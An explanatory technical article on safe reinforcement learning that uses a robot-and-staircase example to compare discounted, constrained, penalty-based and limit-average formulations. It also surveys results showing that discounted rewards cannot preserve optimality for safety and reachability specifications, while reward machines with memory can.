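# Learning safe policies in reinforcement learning: how reward objectives and safety constraints determine what can be learned

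## What is a safe policy, and what does it mean to learn one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Its designer assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and the program searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. Engineers have used the method in games, robotics, data-centre cooling and healthcare. Behaviour that earns a high reward can still cause accidents. For example, a delivery robot that gets more reward for arriving early may learn to take a shortcut past a staircase and occasionally fall down it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement about such accidents and studies how to learn behaviour that meets it.

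The safety requirement can take several mathematical forms. A designer can ask for the highest probability of never failing, cap the expected cost of failures, or subtract a penalty from the reward for each failure. These forms favour different behaviour, and they differ even more in what a program can learn from experience. Some can be learned in every environment from a fixed number of trials, but for others no fixed number is enough for every environment.

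### A robot, a staircase and a detour

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finite sets of S states and A actions, a starting state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

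In this example, a robot starts in a hall and has to reach a charging dock. The short route takes one step past the top of a staircase, where the robot falls with probability p = 0.02 and otherwise reaches the dock. The long route avoids the stairs and takes ten steps, through nine corridor positions. The robot stays at the dock once it arrives, or at the bottom of the stairwell if it falls. There are twelve states: the hall, the nine corridor positions, the dock and the bottom of the stairwell. In the hall, the robot chooses its route with one of two actions. Both actions have the same effect in every other state. A run is the infinite sequence of states and actions that begins in the hall.

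A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the whole history so far. We can compare three policies: always take the short route, always take the long route, and toss a fair coin in the hall to choose between them.

An engineer who knew P could compute the best policy without any learning. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the learner is given the states, the actions and the starting state, but not P. Here, the learner is given the two routes. It is not told that p is 0.02 or that the long corridor is free of danger, and it can find out only by sampling.

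A patrol version of the example differs only in that the dock sends the robot back to the hall, so the trip repeats forever. A robot that always takes the short route survives n trips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 13% for a hundred trips. For any p above zero, its probability of never falling is zero. On the long route, that probability is still one.

### Adding up rewards over an endless run

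Because a run never ends, a plain sum of rewards may be infinite. Researchers use two standard ways around this. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps. The discounted reward of a policy is the expected value

E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every single reward lies between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), a quantity that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call the effective horizon. It measures roughly how far ahead the sum reaches. With γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps: a reward 20 steps away keeps about 36% of its weight, and a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.6%.

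The limit-average reward is the reward per step in the long run, that is, the value that

E((r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t)

approaches as t grows. An average can oscillate for ever without settling, so Alur and colleagues take the lower limit, which always exists. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, use the ordinary limit and assume that under every policy the process settles into a single long-run distribution over states. The one-trip robot violates that assumption, since the dock and the stairwell are both places it never leaves.

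The two formulas can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in the dock, and let γ be 0.95. On the short route a surviving robot collects γ + γ² + … = 19, so the policy is worth 0.98 × 19 = 18.62. The long route is worth only γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) = 11.97, because nine more steps of delay reduce the discounted value more than a 2% risk of losing all reward. The delay doesn't affect the limit average, so the long route scores higher there, with 1 against 0.98.

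### Three formulations, three winners

Under the first formulation, only the probability of never failing counts, not how long the robot takes. The long route is best because it gives a probability of 1.

The second formulation is the constrained MDP, in which the policy maximises one expected return subject to a threshold on another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a ceiling on expected cumulative cost among the most popular ways to express safety. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the ceiling is 0.01, the short route is ruled out because its expected cost is 0.02. The long route is allowed but uses none of the allowance. The best permitted policy is to choose between the two routes by coin toss, which has an expected cost of exactly 0.01.

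The third formulation has no ceiling. The designer subtracts a fixed penalty for a fall, say 100, and maximises what remains.

| Policy | Probability of never falling | Expected cost | Discounted reward | Reward minus a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 1.00 | 0.00 | 11.97 | 11.97 |
| Coin toss | 0.99 | 0.01 | 15.30 | 14.30 |
| Short route | 0.98 | 0.02 | 18.62 | 16.62 |

Each formulation picks a different policy. Changing the penalty in the third formulation cannot make the coin toss the unique best choice. The short route is best for any penalty below about 332 and the long route for any penalty above it, and at the break-even point all three policies tie. The break-even point also depends on p, and would be near 3,500 if p were 0.002. A designer therefore needs to know p roughly to set the penalty correctly, but p is what the learner is supposed to discover.

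Penalties and ceilings are still closely related. Wachi and colleagues point out that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus a weight times cost" equals the value of the reward plus the weight times the value of the cost. Lagrangian methods build on this identity and let the algorithm adjust the weight.

The difference between a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of failure is easier to overlook. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Keeping the expected number low therefore keeps the probability low, but the two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose the unsafe states are a wet patch where a robot can linger. One policy enters the patch in 2% of runs and stays for one step, while another enters it in 1% of runs and stays for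 five. The expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.02 and 0.05, so a limit of 0.03 allows the first policy and excludes the second, even though the second is less likely to enter the patch.

The inequality also requires undiscounted costs. With γ = 0.95, a fall that is certain to happen at step 100 adds only 0.006 to the discounted cost, so a policy that is certain to fall can stay under a limit of 0.01.

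Some researchers therefore constrain the probability directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to stay inside a safe set for a whole episode with at least a given probability. They note that a suitable cost function can imply this condition without being equivalent to it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also require a probability to meet a threshold, even under the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

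### Requirements on whole runs

A condition such as "never fall", which classifies each entire run as good or bad, is called a specification. The value of a policy under a specification is the probability that it produces a good run. A safety specification requires that the run never enters a state marked unsafe, while a reachability specification requires that it eventually enters a target state. In the one-trip example, each policy has the same value under "never fall" as under "eventually dock", because every run ends with the robot either falling or docking. In the patrol version, the two values can differ. Even the short-route robot docks at least once with probability 0.98, but it is certain to fall eventually.

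Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions of this kind. Its formulas combine simple facts about a state, such as "fallen" or "docked", using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time: X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). The safety specification is G(not fallen) and the reachability specification is F(docked). The formula (not fallen) U docked means that the robot must not fall until it docks. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write some textbook control problems in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is G(up), and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G(up).

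Safety and reachability are classes near the bottom of a hierarchy of LTL formulas. A single fall proves that a run is unsafe, but no finite number of safe steps proves that it will stay safe forever. Reachability is the reverse, since finitely many steps can prove success but never failure. The formulas in both classes are those that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "no fall in the next two steps". Yang and colleagues call these formulas finitary, and whether a formula is finitary matters a great deal for learning.

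A broader family, the omega-regular objectives, contains every condition on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, including every LTL formula. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, recall how to reduce any of these objectives to reachability in two steps. The first is to find the states from which some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, which requires knowing only which transitions are possible. The second is to maximise the probability of reaching one of those states. Many theorems about learning from specifications concern reachability because of this reduction.

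### Rewards with memory

An ordinary reward depends only on the current transition. If the robot can climb back up after a fall and continue to the dock, it can reach the state "dock" with or without having fallen, and the reward there cannot depend on whether it fell earlier.

To remedy this, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposed using a finite state machine to determine the rewards. A reward machine has a finite set U of memory states, a starting memory state, a rule that updates the memory when the environment changes state, and a reward function for each memory state. For "never fall", two memory states are enough. The machine starts in "clean" and moves permanently to "failed" when the robot enters the stairwell. The reward is 1 per step in "clean" and 0 in "failed".

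*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which rewards need memory. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once and otherwise waits at home. Every run that meets this requirement ends with the car waiting forever, so its limit-average reward equals the reward for waiting. A car that never visits the station gets the same average. Memoryless rewards therefore cannot distinguish these two behaviours, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A machine that tracks whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one can give a reward only while the count is one.

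Standard algorithms assume a reward without memory, so the product construction moves the memory into the state. A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and a memory state, so twelve environment states and two memory states give 24 pairs. When the robot takes a step, the environment produces the next state s′, and the program computes the next memory state u′ from u and s′ without using P. Alur and colleagues consider this property decisive because it lets a learner simulate the product with access only to the original environment. A policy for the product becomes a policy for the robot that keeps track of u. For an LTL formula, an automaton replaces the reward machine. The product has more states than the environment, and most sample counts depend on the number of states.

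### What the learner may sample

How much a learner can find out depends on how it can query the environment. The least restrictive form of access is a generative model, a simulator that returns an independently sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. With one, an engineer can place a virtual robot in the ninth corridor position and test that spot a thousand times.

The second arrangement allows episodes with resets. Alur and colleagues describe it with two commands, one to return the environment to its starting state and one to take a single step. Each test of the ninth corridor position now takes nine steps of driving first. The third arrangement is one unbroken run with no resets. The one-trip robot then learns almost nothing, because it makes a single trip and stays in the dock or the stairwell forever. Theories of learning without resets therefore tend to assume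 that the agent can always return to where it was. Wachi and colleagues object that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent may not recover from a catastrophic action.

One intermediate form of access to the environment is a local simulator, which can return the learner to any state it has already visited (*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In offline learning, the learner uses a fixed record of data and cannot add to it.

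Yang and colleagues treat learning by episodes as a special case of learning with a generative model, so a proof that something is impossible with a generative model also applies to episodes. Positive results do not carry over in the same way, because an algorithm that relies on choosing the state freely may be useless on a physical robot.

### What counts as having learned

Samples are random, so no algorithm can guarantee the best policy every time. The usual guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), is that after a number N of samples fixed in advance, the algorithm's policy has a value within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Alur and colleagues use a variant in which the algorithm outputs a policy after every step and, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of those policies have values more than ε below optimal.

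The number N can depend on S, A, ε, δ and the size of the specification, but the same N must work for all transition probabilities. Driving the short route 5/p times would expose the staircase with probability above 99%, but this is not a valid plan because calculating 5/p requires knowing p.

For discounted reward, valid plans exist. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) reports that the smallest possible number of samples for episodes of length H grows as SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Discounted problems follow the same scaling, with H near 1/(1 − γ). This number does not depend on p. Roughly speaking, a danger too rare to appear in that many samples is also too rare to change a 20-step return by much. This reasoning does not hold for "never fall" in the patrol version, because any danger, however small, eventually makes failure certain. In 2021, Alur and colleagues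 and Yang and colleagues independently proved that no PAC guarantee exists for such specifications.

These statements use two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. The short route's 2% is how often the robot falls when it follows that policy. The δ in a PAC guarantee bounds the chance that an unlucky batch of samples leads the algorithm to learn a bad policy. Even when δ is small, the learned policy will often fail if every available policy does.

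Learning in the limit is a weaker guarantee. The algorithm keeps producing policies, and with probability 1 their values converge to the optimum, but the guarantee sets no time by which they must be close to it. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that updates its estimates of each action's value after every step, learns in the limit for discounted reward. A user who stops the patrol robot after ten thousand trips has no guarantee about how good its policy is then.

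### Safe afterwards, safe meanwhile

Both definitions apply to the policies that learning produces and do not restrict what happens during learning. In a thousand trial trips along the short route, the robot falls about twenty times. These falls are harmless in a simulator, but the "simulator" in these definitions can also be the physical robot.

Wachi and colleagues accordingly distinguish algorithms that are safe only after convergence from those that are also safe during training. The stricter aim is called *safe exploration*. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), motivated by planetary exploration and healthcare, addresses problems in which the constraints must hold with probability 1 from the first step of training. Under this requirement, the staircase robot cannot try the short route even once unless prior knowledge shows that it is safe. Mestres and colleagues aim for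 an intermediate guarantee. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability each later policy violates the constraint by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the algorithm collects more trial runs per update and its estimates become less biased. Their bound applies to each policy's average over runs, so individual training runs can still end in a collision.

Neither kind of safety implies the other. A learner can fall twenty times and still learn an excellent policy. It can also avoid every fall by always taking the long route, but end with a reward of 11.97 when it could have earned 15.30 while keeping expected cost within a limit of 0.01.

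## Can discounted rewards express the requirement never to fail?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise discounted reward, and some have a PAC guarantee that holds in every environment. An engineer who wants a robot that never falls therefore has good reason to look for a discounted reward that produces one. An obvious choice is a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. A policy then scores zero if it never falls and less than zero if it might, so this reward works whenever at least one policy avoids falls with certainty. It can fail when every policy carries some risk, because discounting makes a late fall count for less than an early one. No choice of reward avoids this problem in every environment.

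### What a translation has to preserve

Alur and colleagues make the question precise by defining an optimality-preserving translation. This is a computable procedure that takes the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels marking states as unsafe or as targets, and the specification. It outputs a reward, and a discount factor if the reward is discounted. The translation preserves optimality if, for every transition function P, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the specification.

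The input leaves out P because the learner does not know it, so a single reward must work for all possible transition probabilities. The definition is otherwise lenient, since the reward may single out one of several equally good policies, and the definition places no requirement on policies that fall slightly short of the maximum reward.

### Why no discounted reward works

Alur and colleagues prove that reachability has no optimality-preserving translation into discounted rewards. Their counterexample has four states: a start, a target, a waiting room and a dead end. The agent's only decision is at the start, where it chooses between a "direct" and a "patient" action. The direct action leads to the target with probability p₁ and otherwise to the dead end. The patient action leads to the waiting room, where at each step the agent stays with probability p₂ and otherwise moves to the target.

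Suppose that some reward and some γ preserve optimality for every p₁ and p₂. We scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The assumption then leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. Set p₁ and p₂ to 1. The direct policy now reaches the target at once and the patient policy waits for ever, so the direct run must earn strictly more. Call the difference g.
2. Choose a number of steps t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most g/2. All the rewards after step t then add up to at most g/2.
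3. Lower p₂ to just below 1, so that the chance of leaving the waiting room within t steps is at most g(1 − γ)/8. No run earns more than 1/(1 − γ), so these early departures add at most g/8 to the patient policy's expected reward. Later departures can add at most g/2.
4. Lower p₁ to just below 1, so that the direct policy loses at most g/4.

The patient policy now reaches the target with probability 1, because it eventually leaves the waiting room. The direct policy reaches it only with probability p₁, so the patient policy is better for the specification. But the direct policy originally earned g more reward than the patient policy. Its reward has fallen by at most g/4, and the patient policy's reward has risen by at most g/2 + g/8. The direct policy therefore still earns at least g/8 more, which contradicts the assumption.

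Giving the reward a memory does not help. The argument uses only the total rewards of two particular runs and a limit on how much later rewards can add, so it also applies to reward machines and even to rewards that depend on the entire history.

For safety, Alur and colleagues say only that the proof is easy to modify. One way is to keep the four states and mark the former target as the failure state. With both probabilities at 1, the direct policy fails and the patient policy never does, so the waiting run must earn more by some amount g. If both probabilities are then lowered slightly, the patient policy is certain to fail eventually, while the direct policy escapes to the harmless dead end with probability 1 − p₁ and is therefore safer. But the patient policy's expected reward drops by at most g/2 + g/8, and the direct policy's rises by at most g/8 if p₁ is close enough to 1, so the patient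 policy still earns at least g/4 more.

In this version, the "safer" policy fails almost every time. The proof needs such an extreme case because it has to rule out every possible reward, including one that gives a very large reward in the dead end. If the reward depends only on failure, much less extreme numbers are enough.

### An early risk against a slow one

Suppose a robot has two options. Option A fails at step 0 with probability 0.01 and never fails after that. Option B fails with probability 0.0001 at every step. Under the specification "never fail", A has a value of 0.99 and B has a value of 0, because B is certain to fail eventually.

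A discounted penalty of 1 for failure gives a failure at step T the weight γᵀ. The expected discounted failure of A is 0.01 for every γ. If p_B is B's probability of failing at each step, its expected discounted failure is

p_B + γ(1 − p_B)p_B + γ²(1 − p_B)²p_B + … = p_B / (1 − γ(1 − p_B)).

With γ = 0.99 this is about 0.0099, slightly less than A's 0.0100. A learner that minimises discounted failure therefore chooses the option that is certain to fail.

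| γ | A | B, failing once in 10,000 steps | B, failing once in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0100 | 0.0909 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0100 | 0.5000 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0100 | 0.9091 | 0.0909 |

If p_A is A's probability of failing, A ranks above B only when γ exceeds (1 − p_B/p_A)/(1 − p_B). This threshold is about 0.9901 when p_B is one in 10,000 and about 0.9999 when it is one in a million. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must therefore exceed roughly p_A/p_B steps, which is 100 and 10,000 steps respectively. For any γ below 1, B ranks above A if p_B is small enough.

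Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1, called a Blackwell-optimal policy. But how close γ must be depends on P, and here on B's unknown failure rate.

### What a larger penalty can do

If the reward depends only on failure, increasing the penalty for failure doesn't change which option scores higher, because a penalty of K multiplies both options' scores by the same number. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of one million gives A a score of −10,000 and B a score of about −9,902, so B still scores higher.

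A larger penalty does matter when there is also a task reward, because K then determines how much reward the learner will give up to reduce discounted failure. In a finite MDP, a large enough K makes the learner minimize discounted failure first and use the task reward only to break ties. If some policy never fails, the minimum is zero and only policies that never fail achieve it, so a large enough penalty gives the right answer for any γ. If every policy has some risk of failure, the same penalty makes the learner choose B over A at γ = 0.99.

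Roughly, K has to exceed the extra reward a risky policy earns divided by the extra risk it takes, so the staircase robot needed a penalty about ten times as large when p was ten times smaller. Since p can be arbitrarily small, there is no upper limit on the penalty a designer might need.

The picture is better in deterministic systems, where each action has only one possible outcome. For these, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is enough. They divide the states into those from which a controller can avoid failure for ever and those from which failure is inevitable. A falling robot that has not yet hit the ground is in an inevitable-failure state. Their theorem assumes that failure follows within at most T steps of entering such a state. Every penalty above the following threshold then makes all optimal policies safe, and makes them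 the best among safe policies:

K* = [R_doomed · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_safe] / γᵀ.

R_doomed is the highest reward available once failure is inevitable. R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that keeps failure avoidable, and R_leave is the highest reward for any other step. V_safe is the best safe policy's lowest value over all states where failure is still avoidable. The numerator is an upper bound on how much more a doomed run can earn than a safe one. The divisor γᵀ is the smallest weight the penalty can have when failure occurs. Randomness would break this argument, because the penalty's expected weight would also depend on the probability of failing, which can be arbitrarily small.

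Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a simpler threshold for deterministic systems. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian, where the time the car needs to brake to a stop limits how far ahead a planner has to look. Their penalty is a charge of K at every step after failure, for ever. If failure becomes certain at most H steps before it happens, an unsafe action earns at most (r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ)/(1 − γ), while a safe action guarantees at least r_min/(1 − γ). Safe actions are therefore better whenever

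K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 per step for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 23,000 for H = 1,000. Massiani and colleagues found the same exponential growth. They advise penalising the earliest state in which failure is inevitable, such as leaving the edge of a shelf, instead of waiting for the impact.

The task reward also affects the threshold. With no task reward, any positive penalty works in the deterministic setting. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they gave a reward of 1 per step for being near the right altitude, regardless of speed, the failure penalty had to be at least 111. When they gave negative reward for high speeds and thruster use, it had to be at least 136. In the first case the satellite could collect reward on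 its way to failure, and in the second it received negative reward while it was still safe.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, studied random environments in which the agent has to reach a goal and rewards are not discounted. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability is not zero. A penalty larger than

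(R_max − R_min) · D/C

is enough to make every optimal policy safe, provided that it also exceeds the worst ordinary reward. Here D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference that the choice makes to the probability of ending safely from any state; C is the smallest of these differences. The formula is again a ratio of reward to risk, since the safest policy can give up at most (R_max − R_min) · D in task reward and must gain at least C in safety.

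Both quantities depend on P. In a four-state example, an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and moves in the wrong direction with probability p. The formula gives a penalty of 2 at p = 0, 10 at p = 0.4 and 100 at p = 0.49. This is better treated as a sufficient threshold than as the exact one Nangue Tasse and colleagues present, because a direct calculation at p = 0.4 shows that any penalty above about 2.7 already makes the safer policy optimal for this reward.

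Choosing an enormous penalty would avoid these calculations, but it can slow learning, even though in theory penalties above the threshold do no harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid with a lava square and random slips. With small penalties the agent kept falling into the lava, and large ones lengthened training. Their own algorithm sets the penalty during learning, using the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. This treats C as 1, which is exact only in deterministic environments.

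The exact guarantee also disappears under entropy regularisation, a popular technique that adds a bonus for choosing actions at random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in deterministic systems, no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained problem exactly, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. Larger penalties come arbitrarily close, and above a finite threshold the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained solution. Engineers still choose penalties by hand. For example, the experiments in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include two penalty baselines, with penalties of 1 and 1,000.

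### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed how rewards are discounted instead of the size of the penalty. Their method covers every LTL formula. It combines the environment with an automaton for the formula, which turns the task into visiting certain "accepting" states infinitely often. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ_B. In every other state, it receives no reward, and later rewards are multiplied by γ, which is closer to 1. Both factors approach 1, but γ does so faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0, as it does when γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ).

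A run that keeps visiting accepting states collects nearly (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, because the discounting between visits becomes negligible. A run with only n visits collects at most 1 − γ_Bⁿ, which tends to 0 as γ_B approaches 1. The expected total therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 on a simulated robot that slips sideways in one step out of five. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned to take a longer route that was safe with probability 1 instead of a short one with a 20% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

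They also proved that each MDP has a threshold below 1 such that, when γ is above it, every optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. One can find the threshold by taking the smallest nonzero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, then raising γ until every policy's expected total is within half that difference of its true probability. Both steps require P, so a learner that does not know P cannot compute the threshold.

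Options A and B show what can go wrong below it. For "never fail", every state before a failure is accepting, so a run that fails at step T has a return of 1 − γ_Bᵀ. With γ_B = 0.99, A is worth 0.9900 and B about 0.9901. B therefore scores higher under this scheme, as it does under ordinary discounting, whatever the value of γ.

Later work has refined these rewards but still relies on the unknown threshold. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) requires γ to be large enough for the gap between the best policy and the next best, and that gap again depends on P. The corresponding theorem in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that a suitable γ and a suitable limit on rewards exist, but not how to find them.

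Setting γ to exactly 1 and keeping only γ_B below 1 does not solve the problem either, and it creates a new one. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution. Learning algorithms rely on this equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a robot stuck forever at the bottom of a stairwell with no reward, the equation with γ = 1 becomes V = V, which any number solves. An algorithm can therefore settle on a high value for a state where the robot has already failed. Xuan and colleagues restore a unique solution by requiring the value to be 0 in every group of states that a failed run can never leave. The original problem remains, because γ_B is still below 1 and all the discounting for "never fail"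 comes from γ_B.

*DeepLTL* (2024) uses "eventual discounting", which applies the discount only when the run visits an accepting state. This corrects cases where ordinary discounting ranks a risky policy higher because that policy reaches accepting states sooner. But for "never fail", every safe step is an accepting visit, so eventual discounting ranks A and B in the same order as before.

### When discounting is the right choice

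Preferring B is a mistake only if the robot has to run for ever. Over a mission of n steps, B fails with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which stays below A's 1% for up to 100 steps. B is therefore safer for missions this short, even though its value under the "never fail" objective is zero.

Alur and colleagues use the fact that lowering a discount factor has the same effect as adding a chance that the run ends after each step. If a mission ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, the expected discounted failure is exactly the probability of failing before the mission ends. With γ = 0.99, the mission lasts 100 steps on average, and B's 0.99% is its true probability of failing during the mission. An engineer who knows roughly how long the robot will be in service can choose γ to match, without knowing any transition probability.

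There is also good reason to care more about early failures than late ones. A robot that breaks down in ten years can do useful work in the meantime, and there is time to prepare for its repair or replacement. When every policy is certain to fail eventually, they all have value zero under "never fail", so a robot that lasts a day scores the same as one that lasts a decade. Discounting favours the robot that lasts longer. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds this preference into the specification language.

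These arguments support choosing a discount factor to reflect the length of the mission or the harm an early failure would do, but not using a conventional value such as 0.99 for a robot that has to patrol indefinitely. A designer who requires a system never to fail needs a reward whose weight does not shrink over time. Alur and colleagues show that limit-average rewards can provide one for safety and reachability.

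## Can limit-average rewards express it?

Limit-average rewards can express "never fall" using a reward machine with two memory states, "clean" and "failed". The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first failure and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues prove that, in every environment, a policy's limit-average reward under this machine equals the probability that the policy never fails.

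### Why the two numbers agree

Let T be the step at which a run first fails, with T infinite if it never does. A run that fails collects T in total, however long it continues, so its average after t steps is at most T/t and tends to 0. A run that never fails has an average of 1 throughout. The expected average after t steps, taken over all runs, is

(P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > t − 1)) / t.

The terms in this sum decrease towards the probability of never failing. When a sequence converges, its running average converges to the same limit, so the limit-average reward equals that probability.

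This argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the designer can write the machine without knowing them. The translation also preserves more than optimality. The two values are equal for every policy, so if a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, its probability of never failing is too. Swapping the two rewards gives a machine for reachability, whose reward is 0 until the run enters a target state and 1 from then on.

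The impossibility proof for discounted rewards relied on a step t after which the remaining rewards together hardly mattered. A limit average has no such step, because the rewards before any fixed step don't affect it. A late failure therefore counts as much as an early one.

Limit-average rewards correctly rank options A (a single 1% risk at step 0) and B (a risk of 0.0001 at every step) from the discounting example, giving them values of 0.99 and 0. However, this difference takes a long time to appear. B's expected average is 0.995 after 100 steps, 0.63 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million, and it stays above A's for roughly the first 200 steps. If B's risk were one in a million per step, its average would stay above A's for about 20,000 steps. No fixed number of steps is long enough for every failure rate, and limit-average rewards have no PAC guarantee.

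### What goes wrong without memory

A simpler design, which uses no memory, gives a penalty of 1 for each failure and averages the penalties over time. The average measures how often failures happen, not whether one ever does. A robot that falls once every 1,000 steps and climbs back up each time has an average penalty of only 0.001, although it is certain to fall.

The two measures can also rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of starting in a faulty mode where it fails at every step, and otherwise never fails. Its average cost is 0.01 and its probability of never failing is 0.99. The robot that falls once every 1,000 steps has a tenth of that average cost, but its probability of never failing is zero. A robot that falls once and then patrols safely forever has an average cost of zero.

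Choosing different memoryless rewards does not help if the robot can recover from a fall. If some memoryless reward made every optimal policy safe, we could change one of these policies so that the robot first falls down the stairs on purpose, climbs back to the hall and then behaves as before. The changed policy would have the same limit average because the fall and the climb take only finitely many steps. It would therefore also be optimal, even though the robot is certain to fall. Memoryless rewards fail in the petrol-station example for the same reason.

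Memory is unnecessary when the robot can never leave a failure state. The current state then shows whether the robot has failed, so a reward of 1 in safe states and 0 in failure states gives the same result as the machine. An engineer can create this situation in a simulator by ending the run at the first failure and setting the reward to 0 from then on. This barely enlarges the learning problem, because all the "failed" pairs in the product MDP have the same reward and can be merged into one. However, once the robot has fallen, the reward gives it no incentive to avoid a second fall.

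### Requirements that recur for ever

Some requirements are neither safety nor reachability. For example, a patrol robot may have to return to its dock infinitely often, which is written G F(docked) in LTL. The two-state safety machine reads only labels such as "fallen", not the underlying states and actions, so it works in any environment that uses those labels. Alur and colleagues prove that no such label-only machine exists for "infinitely often".

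The obvious candidate is a reward of 1 for each step in the dock. Suppose one action leads to staying in the dock forever with probability 0.99, and otherwise to a dead end. Another action always leads to a patrol that docks once every 1,000 steps. The first action has an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.001 for the patrol, even though the first action meets the requirement with probability only 0.99 and the patrol meets it with probability 1.

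The proof shows that every finite label-only machine has a similar weakness. Here b is the event that has to recur, and the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. If b holds at every step, the machine eventually goes round a cycle of memory states, and likewise if b never holds. An environment can offer a choice between two such runs, so every cycle of the first kind must have a higher average reward than every cycle of the second. The machine has finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest difference, g.
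2. Within a group of memory states that the machine can never leave, find a cycle without b. From one of its memory states, there is also a detour that begins with b and returns to the same place.
3. Let a run go round the cycle without b many times, take the detour once, and repeat this for ever. Event b now happens infinitely often. With enough rounds between detours, the average reward is at most g/2 above that of the cycle without b.
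4. Offer the agent a choice between this run and one in which b holds at every step, but which the agent reaches only with probability p and otherwise ends in a dead end. For p close enough to 1, the second option still earns at least g/4 more. It satisfies the requirement only with probability p, while the first satisfies it with certainty.

This argument relies on fixing the machine first and then building an environment in which b is rare enough to make the machine fail. Alur and colleagues therefore left open whether a designer could succeed by building a different machine for each set of states and actions.

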